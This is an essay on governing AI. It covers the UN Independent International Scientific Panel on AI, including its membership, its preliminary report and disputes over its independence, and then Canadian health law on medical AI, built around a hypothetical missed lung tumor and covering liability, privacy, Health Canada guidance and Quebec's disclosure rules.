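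More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Although the resolution had passed by consensus, the United States objected to what its representative called "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit, because there were about 65 applicants for each seat and the criteria were too broad to show why one applicant was chosen over another.

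The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but it does not bar company employees. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. The members include people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director of Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. Morse and colleagues would have kept all five off their main committee and heard from industry through a separate advisory council.

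| | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Council of 40 states, committee of 15–20 experts, four working groups | One panel of 40 experts, which can set up working groups |
| Experts' term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Company employees | None on the committee, up to three in each working group | Can serve if they disclose their interests |
| Role of states in the report | Can add footnotes, can amend by a two-thirds vote, must approve the whole | Can comment, but do not approve it |
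| Outside views | Standing councils for industry and for civil society | Informal consultation of outside experts |
| Publications | Annual report, half-yearly reports from each working group, special reports | Annual report, thematic briefs when the panel sees a need |

The panel deals with politicians mainly at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting created by the same resolution, where it presents its report. Its co-chairs also take questions and comments from the General Assembly up to twice a year. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel for administrative guidance, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is much less like the IPCC than the one Morse and colleagues proposed.

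The outcome is consistent with the emphasis on independence in Mila's paper, but the paper did not necessarily influence it. The negotiators had already called for "independent and evidence-based" assessments in their March 2025 draft, and many other organizations were submitting proposals.

### The first report

At its first meeting, on March 3, 2026, the panel elected as co-chairs Bengio, who teaches at Régis's university, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on July 1, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

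The panel found that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Prud'homme had used the same phrase in Montreal when he presented the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

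The report has a section on human rights, and the panel found that dozens of instruments are already meant to build ethics and rights into AI systems. But it judged them fragmented and wrote that their effectiveness is rarely measured. This finding could be useful to Régis and her co-authors because their briefs ask governments for more registers, codes and impact assessments.

The report makes no policy recommendations because the resolution asks for work that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase Régis had found particularly interesting. Under that mandate, the panel can tell governments that developers do many of their own safety tests and explain what is wrong with that, but it cannot tell governments to require outside tests. Bengio said that recommendations would politicize and "pollute" the panel's work, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches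 Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

The panel's findings are harder to separate from policy advice than this suggests. The panel wrote that closing the gaps it had found requires "sustained investment" in governments' ability to shape and evaluate AI, which a finance minister could easily read as advice. At the launch, Guterres gave advice that the panel could not, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

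A panel could also go beyond describing a problem and set out several policies with the likely effects of each, leaving the choice to governments. Bengio and a fellow speaker said at another event that such a "policy-options" layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Such options would help small states most, since they have few experts to turn a finding into a draft law. The resolution does not seem to forbid this approach, although companies and governments would fight over which options were included.

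### Is the panel independent?

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They do not oppose the idea of a panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it, and they work at the AI Policy Lab, which had wanted the panel to do more.

They were unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as governments can at the IPCC by approving the summary line by line. The UN has a good answer to this concern, since neither governments nor the UN itself approves the findings, and panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

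The critics' case is stronger on money and private interests. The panel named its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions or the members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture. The UN replies that members must disclose their interests to it, but nobody else can check those disclosures. Publishing them is feasible, since the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

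Members are unpaid, and a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned in October 2025 that experts from poorer countries might struggle to take part. The institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* also cited the cost of producing reports. The resolution's remedy is voluntary donations, including for travel. These help experts take part but create the dependence that worries Tucker and colleagues, who suggest pooling the contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work.

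The secretariat is another weak point. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it, although Oweke says member states had been unwilling to give the office that job and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy agenda. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three people who helped draft and edit the report answered to the panel on its substance. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies also worked on the report, but the preliminary report does not say whether they answered to the panel.

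Some of the criticism concerns the science. The panel presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail, so readers can't tell where the 40 experts disagreed or how strongly. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing positions with the evidence for each, much as Morse and colleagues had proposed. They also point out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but itself relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Leaving such evidence out would make the report worse, since much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from these sources, but the panel could easily mark where each figure came from.

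Tucker and colleagues also think the report devotes too much space to frontier models and catastrophic risk, and too little to existing harms and laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. The panel does cover children's safety, sexual deepfakes and languages that AI serves badly, so the disagreement is about proportion. But without a published method for choosing topics, outsiders cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of the best-known members. Three months was probably too short for 40 people to agree on such a method and also write the report, which is the trade-off between speed and rigor that Régis had described.

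The United States raised a more basic objection, saying it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel, however, has no authority to set or enforce rules. Governments cannot edit its reports, but they keep a good deal of power over it through the General Assembly, which can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, the year the first comprehensive report is due.

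## Regulating AI in health care

The UN panel can inform governments but cannot bind anyone. Binding rules on AI come mostly from national and provincial law. Canada has many of them in health care, the field where Régis began. The federal government licenses medical devices, each province and territory has its own patient safety and privacy laws, the health professions largely regulate themselves, and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

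In *AI and Health Law* (2021), Régis and Colleen Flood, a health law professor now at Queen's University in Ontario, called the provincial and territorial laws a "patchwork" that makes clear, coordinated regulation difficult. They warned that the system might fail to deter harmful tools, such as biased algorithms. It might also keep good tools out of hospitals that cannot tell what privacy law requires or when they could be sued.

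### A missed tumor

Suppose a hospital buys AI software that reads chest scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist with a long queue agrees. Eight months later the patient, a woman, learns that she has lung cancer and that the tumor was visible on the scan.

Health Canada, the federal regulator, had the earliest chance to prevent this. Software with a medical purpose such as diagnosis counts as a medical device, and a tool like this one needs a license before anyone can sell it. Reviewers might have noticed that the manufacturer had tested it on few patients like her. Henderson, Flood and Scassa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*, argue that regulators must look for such weaknesses before licensing and at least make sure that doctors and affected patients know about them. The manufacturer may be liable if its product was defective or it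 hid a known weakness. But the legal scholar Michael Da Silva points out in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence-powered liability shakes up the medical field* that the federal rules cover only the sale and importation of devices. If the hospital's own engineers had built the software, it might have reached the patient without federal review.

Provincial law governs the hospital. The hospital could have tested the software on its own old scans, tracked what the software missed and given radiologists enough time to disagree with it. The hospital may be liable if it ignored known errors or trained its staff badly, but it is unclear how much local testing its general duties require. Privacy rules complicate the testing, because finding missed tumors means linking old scans to later diagnoses.

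The radiologist belongs to a self-regulating profession. The provincial college of physicians could have set standards for working with such software, and it can discipline a doctor who falls below them. However, it has no power over the company, and disciplining the doctor does not compensate the patient.

To get compensation, she would have to go to court. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025) explain in *High-reward, high-risk technologies* that in many legal systems she would need to prove a fault, an injury and a causal link between them. Doctors usually owe reasonable care rather than a good result, so missing the tumor is not in itself a fault. The judge asks what a "reasonably diligent" doctor would have done, and nobody knows yet what that means when the doctor uses AI. Corfmat and her co-authors expect judges to require at least a sufficient understanding of the tool, based on the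 supplier's explanations, but they knew of no major decision on this question.

Causation may be even harder to prove. The patient has to find out that the hospital used AI, then show why the radiologist should have overruled it and that earlier treatment would probably have helped. If the software works worse for people of her sex or ethnic origin, she might also claim discrimination. Henderson and colleagues consider negligence law, human rights legislation and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms all insufficient for people harmed by biased medical AI.

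Everyone involved can also blame someone else. The radiologist relied on a licensed device, the manufacturer relied on a radiologist to check its output, and the hospital relied on both.

### Why a safe device can still fail

In *Implementing good governance strategies for human-centered AI in healthcare*, a chapter of *Human-Centered AI*, Da Silva, Denis and Régis (2024) call for combining at least two strategies. The normative strategy protects people's interests through regulation, with regulators checking that a tool is safe enough and respects principles such as objective performance and accountability. In the contextual strategy, developers and users adapt the tool to the various interests they find in the place where people will use it, so that it has practical value as well as good test results.

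The scan example shows why both rules and attention to context matter. A license can show that the software finds most tumors under test conditions, but it cannot settle when the radiologist should see the software's answer. Seeing it before looking at the scan saves time but encourages the radiologist to agree with it, while seeing it afterwards keeps the two readings independent. The right choice depends on staffing, caseload and the layout of the screen. Attention to context without rules would be no better, since a busy department may love a tool that saves an hour a day and never notice what it misses.

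A regulator can enforce licensing rules by refusing a license. The contextual strategy is much harder to enforce, because a patient can hardly sue over a failure to adapt the software to the ward.

Corfmat and her co-authors use an existing term, the "AI chasm", for the gap between the many systems that companies develop and sell and the few that work in real care. They attribute it partly to developers not knowing what hospitals and patients need, and partly to unresolved ethical and legal questions. They want investment in showing that a system can run in its intended setting and adds something to conventional care.

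### Where law stops and ethics begins

Corfmat and colleagues wrote for health professionals, who they believe get little help in telling legal problems from ethical ones. They analyzed literature on the ethics and law of health AI, along with ethics charters, guides and legal instruments. They grouped the most frequent issues into six categories, then separated the ethical and legal sides of each. They don't report their search terms or the number of works they analyzed, so the article is better read as an expert overview than as a measurement of the field.

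Law, in their account, consists of general rules that bind everyone in a given place at a given time and that courts or police enforce. Ethics is voluntary. It comes from philosophy and, more recently, the social sciences, and it involves continual reflection on one's choices. Law sets the minimum duty and determines whether a doctor can do something, while ethics concerns whether the doctor should.

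They illustrate the difference with an example from Quebec, where a patient has a right to know which professional will carry out a treatment, but not necessarily whether that professional used AI to make the diagnosis. A doctor might therefore be legally allowed not to mention the AI and still ask whether it is right to leave it out.

The line between law and ethics is not always clear. Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati (2025), in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, think that Quebec physicians will probably have to disclose their use of AI anyway, because their code of ethics demands "free and enlightened consent" and they can be disciplined for breaking it. Corfmat and her co-authors acknowledge that they left out many of the connections between law and ethics to make the distinction clearer, but those connections may matter most to a doctor deciding what to tell a patient.

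### Privacy, liability and oversight

Medical privacy has a practical purpose as well as a moral one. Patients who fear exposure tell their doctors less, which harms their care and medical research. But sharing data can help the patient, protect others from disease or advance research. AI worsens this conflict because it needs a lot of data and can re-identify people by combining datasets, while thorough anonymization makes the data less useful. Facts that are harmless alone, such as a person's daily calories and weight, can also become sensitive when combined.

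Many privacy laws require an organization to state in advance why it is collecting data and to collect only what it needs for that purpose. Developers of deep learning systems often do not know beforehand which data will be useful. Corfmat and her co-authors conclude that these principles will "probably need to be revisited or relaxed" if legislators want AI to spread widely. This is a striking concession in an article co-written by a human rights scholar, but it is conditional. Legislators could also decide that some systems are not worth the loss of privacy, or open health data only to approved researchers under tight security. The article notes, however, that researchers find the current process for getting health data long and discouraging.

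In discussing liability, Corfmat and her co-authors trace errors to several sources. Programmers make mistakes, training data can be poor, and tiny malicious changes to a scan can cause a neural network to detect a cancer that isn't there. Users may misread a correct result or ignore it. Some error is also unavoidable, because programs for very complex problems search for a reasonably good answer in an acceptable time. Corfmat and her co-authors report the view that the creators of an autonomous system should be liable for the damage if a clinician used it as instructed. They do not settle how to divide responsibility when, as with the scan, the doctor makes the final decision but cannot see how the software reached its result.

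Evaluation usually covers effectiveness, quality and safety. The article suggests adding an ethical assessment of individual and collective benefits and risks, and continuing to check systems once they are in use. Continued checks matter most for software that keeps learning. Henderson and colleagues explain that such software can steadily improve for the kinds of patients it is often used for while working less well for others.

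Apps that track sleep, fitness or hormonal cycles often escape evaluation because they do not legally count as medical devices. Their makers may publish ethics charters or award themselves quality labels, which few users can check. Corfmat and her co-authors warn of "ethics washing" and want public authorities to act.

They treat the other three categories in the same two-sided way:

| Issue | Ethical side | Legal side |
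|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can patients challenge a treatment if the doctor cannot explain why the software suggested it? | Does consent to care include consent to the use of AI? |
| Bias | Should anyone introduce a system already known to reproduce social inequality? | How can a patient prove discrimination without access to the data and the model? |
| Work | Which tasks should people keep, and will doctors lose skills they stop using? | Must doctors be able to explain an AI system's output? Could patients have a right to an "AI doctor"? |

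Their example of bias is an algorithm that used past medical costs to estimate how much care people needed. Black patients had cost less at the same level of illness, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk.

The authors state that their six categories are not exhaustive, that their discussion is broad and not specific to any one country, and that they did not choose a single ethical theory. They criticize the dominance of a few rich countries in the ethical debate, but their own legal examples come from the United States, Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom. A hospital in Senegal could use their list of questions but would get little help in answering them.

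### Training, support and better tools

The article ends with three priorities. One is to teach health professionals about AI, at university and throughout their careers. The article cites a Canadian study in which more than half of healthcare students either did not know what AI was or thought it irrelevant to their field. Students today have probably used AI, but using a chatbot does not teach them when to distrust an AI tool that reads medical scans.

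Another is support during use. Each institution would have a committee of ethicists, engineers, health professionals, patients, administrators and a lawyer, which would have to approve an AI tool before anyone used it. This adds a decision-maker to the contextual strategy. Someone at the hospital would have been responsible for asking how the scan software performed on local patients.

Finally, the paper proposes that designers build ethical and legal reflection into the tools. For example, the software might warn a doctor that the data just entered are unusual and could distort the result. Doctors already click past many drug warnings, and the paper acknowledges that the prompts must stay light. It also proposes requiring professionals to report problems through the tool itself. For the missed tumor, this may be the most useful idea, since twenty similar reports would suggest a defect where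 a single radiologist's error would look like bad luck. But a doctor who reports a miss may create evidence for a lawsuit, so the duty would work much better if the law protected such reports.

### What Canada has changed

On February 5, 2025, three weeks after the article appeared, Health Canada published guidance for manufacturers seeking licenses for machine-learning devices in all but the lowest of its four risk classes, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar. Another law firm, Fasken (2025), explains that manufacturers should now describe how they have applied recognized good practice in machine learning throughout the product's life. Health Canada also wants them to consider how a device performs across sexes, genders and other groups.

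The main novelty is the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer sets out how it intends to change its model. Health Canada can authorize those changes before they happen. The scan company could then retrain its software on data from more varied patients without a new application for each update. This partly addresses the complaint that device law was made for products that stay the same.

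Health Canada can also attach conditions to a license. An official told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that the agency now uses these conditions to require that higher-risk devices be monitored after sale to check that the data hold for the wider Canadian population. Health Canada issued further guidance on such conditions in spring 2026, according to NSF (2026), a testing and certification organization.

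In *Canada: Regulation of Medical Devices with AI* (May 2025), Flood still listed several gaps: heavy reliance on vendors' own risk assessments, weak coverage of tools within hospitals, too little attention to bias, and too much faith in a "human-in-the-loop". She also objected that monitoring after sale depends on self-reporting. This is a particular problem when AI misses a tumor, because the hospital learns of the later diagnosis but the manufacturer may not. Da Silva, Flood and Herder had warned in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2023) that monitoring would depend on the regulator's capacity and competence, and on investment in both.

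Quebec has gone furthest on patients' rights. Under Law 5, its health information law, a health body that makes a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" must tell the person affected that it has done so. On request, it must also give the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person must be able to present their case to someone who can review it. These rights are close to the remedy that Régis and her co-authors recommend for public administration.

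But Noë and colleagues point out that the word "exclusively" may leave out most medical AI. Because the radiologist looked at the scan, the patient probably has no right under this provision to an explanation of the software's result. Under European guidelines on a similar rule, a token human check does not count, and Quebec's courts could follow them. Otherwise a patient would have stronger rights against software working alone than against software whose results a doctor routinely approves. Noë and her co-authors doubt that a broader right would help, because physicians cannot explain systems they did not build. That is a good reason to place the duty to explain on manufacturers and hospitals as well, which they also favor.

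The federal government had planned a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated systems according to the intensity of their impact. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The bill also contained a privacy act that would have covered commercial systems that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it, which would have avoided the problem with "exclusively".

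AIDA has no direct successor. In June 2026 the government introduced an AI strategy and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The privacy bill, C-36, would recognize privacy as a fundamental right (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). That could strengthen patients' control over their data, but it would do little for a woman who complains that the software was wrong. Federal, provincial and territorial ministers have also endorsed shared principles for AI in health, including safety, equity and accountability. The principles are soft law, and Quebec did not join (*Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence*, 2026).

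### Can trained clinicians catch the errors?

With so much left open, much depends on the doctor. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) examines what Canadian physicians ask about AI when they call the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which gives legal help to about 95% of the country's practicing doctors. Of more than 12,000 cases between March 2023 and February 2025, 46 were about AI.

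Most cases concerned administrative tools, especially "AI scribes" that write up a consultation, and only a few concerned diagnosis. Doctors asked whether they needed a patient's consent, whether a draft recording belonged to the medical record, whether software that met American privacy law also met Canadian law, and whether a contract would protect them if the AI made an error. The sample is small, and people who call a legal helpline ask legal questions, so these cases cannot show how worried doctors are in general.

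Training doctors in how a neural network works will not teach them to judge whether an indemnity clause is adequate. The committee that Corfmat and her co-authors propose would include a lawyer, but 40 of the 46 cases came from family medicine, and a small clinic cannot staff such a committee. A province or a medical college could review common products and contracts once for everybody.

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians tried to diagnose simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

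A doctor who is right less often than the software will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Doctors are just as likely to accept a wrong answer from the software. Corfmat and her co-authors acknowledge this tendency to defer, which the Spanish police also showed with their risk algorithm. The law may encourage it, because once a tool is clearly better than most physicians, a court could fault a doctor who ignored it.

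Radiologists may still be useful despite these results, because the cases were simulated, the physicians were generalists, and doctors were compared with AI rather than AI alone with AI checked by a doctor. A less accurate reader can still improve a more accurate one's results if the two miss different tumors. Radiologists would then need training in where a particular system fails, which general AI literacy does not cover. A hospital could find these failures, and whether a radiologist catches them, by comparing what the software, the radiologist and the two together miss on the hospital's past scans. Health Canada does not ask hospitals to do this in its guidance, because the guidance is for manufacturers.
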